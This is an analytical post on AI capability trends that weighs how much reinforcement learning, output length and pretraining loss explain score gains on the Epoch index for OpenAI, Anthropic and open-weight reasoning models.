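In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to RL. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 11 months later, so the score rose at about 24 points a year with almost no reduction in pretraining loss.

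The comparison shows how much post-training can add to a base model, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer outputs, because o3 could reason at length while GPT-4o usually answered directly. If the split Ord found for Claude Sonnet 3.7 also applied to these models, RL at a fixed output length would account for only 2 to 8 of the 22 points. This is a loose illustration, because the index and the individual tests use different scales. Improved fine-tuning data could also explain part of the gain.

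The comparison can be extended to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, because Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss was still about the same then. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, only three points above o3, which was released eight months earlier. The Pro versions, which use more compute per answer, improved more, gaining 7.6 points between June and December in the table of record scores.

| Comparison at similar loss | Time between releases | Gain | Points a year |
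|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | 22 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | 8 months | 3 | 4.5 |
| o3-pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 months | 7.6 | 15 |

Both later rates are lower than the first, as expected if the move to reasoning brought a large initial gain and further RL brought less. The size of the drop is very uncertain. GPT-5.2's score could plausibly be anywhere from 149 to 157, and Epoch AI's tables differ by more than a point on o3-pro. Some of OpenAI's progress may also have gone into answering with fewer tokens, since GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens on the two tests Ord examined. An index that doesn't limit how many tokens each model uses would not capture that improvement.

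Open-weight models provide a broader sample. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from two things, its base model's loss and its release date:

score = constant + p × loss + q × date

The coefficient q is the yearly improvement among models with equally good base models. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The formula explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Small changes in method hardly altered the result. Larger changes, such as using models from a single company, could alter it more, but the error bars of every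 variant included 52 per cent.

All 19 were already reasoning models, so the estimate excludes the initial gain from moving from direct answers to reasoning. It therefore suggests that post-training kept adding a good deal after that gain. The rate of 6.9 points a year is also far below the 24-point difference between GPT-4o and o3, though the companies and base models differ.

But the estimate includes every improvement outside pretraining loss, such as better fine-tuning data, longer outputs and distillation. A small model trained on a larger model's reasoning benefits from the larger model's pretraining, and this appears in the formula as a gain at fixed loss. The ratio also compares different groups: the 6.9 is an average over all 19 models, including some with only 8 billion parameters, while the 13.3 is for the leaders. Ivanov left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it did not fit on the available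 machine, so the largest open models have little influence on the result.

Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. It is also hard to use for judging returns to RL, because the formula assumes a constant yearly improvement. If gains at fixed loss were large in early 2025 and small in 2026, the formula would give only the average. Nineteen models over 18 months are probably too few to measure a change in the rate, and the estimate doesn't include how much RL each developer used.

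### Separate accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic

If scaling up RL gives a large one-time benefit, companies that scaled it at different times should have sped up at different times. nostalgebraist finds this pattern in the Epoch index. The best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but only because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their old rate until late 2025, then also began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and it caught up and took the lead after its own speedup.

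If RL caused OpenAI's acceleration and coding agents then sped up research everywhere, OpenAI should have accelerated a second time, but each company accelerated only once. This supports nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI.

The doubling has also lasted. OpenAI's scores have stayed on a steeper line since 2024, whereas a one-time gain would have raised them and then let them return to their earlier pace. If RL alone produced the steeper line, its benefits did not run out when Ord expected. But the flat loss and smaller gains of late 2025, followed by better base models in 2026, suggest that RL drove the early part of the line and pretraining increasingly took over. Techkoll reports that METR has a similar hypothesis, in which better use of output tokens gave way to better base models.

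Several facts suggest that RL is not the only cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, well before its scores began rising faster, so nostalgebraist's account holds only if Anthropic's RL stayed fairly small for most of that year. Anthropic has not published figures that would show whether it did. METR also thinks Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen faster in 2026. As Kaplan points out, RL does not affect that loss, so some of the company's recent progress must come from elsewhere.

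Progress also did not speed up across all of Anthropic's models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the trend line up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the normal error, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. A general improvement in Anthropic's RL should have raised the Opus model's score too. The trend line includes a few models from after late 2025, which would hide part of such an improvement, but probably not all of it.

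Mythos is probably a much larger model than Opus, so its size could explain the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump on its own but not against this combination. METR hid the names of unreleased models, so dprkay had to guess which were in the Mythos family. If the guess is right, the underlying acceleration is closer to 60 per cent than to a doubling, and pretraining a larger model explains part of the improvement that nostalgebraist attributes to RL.
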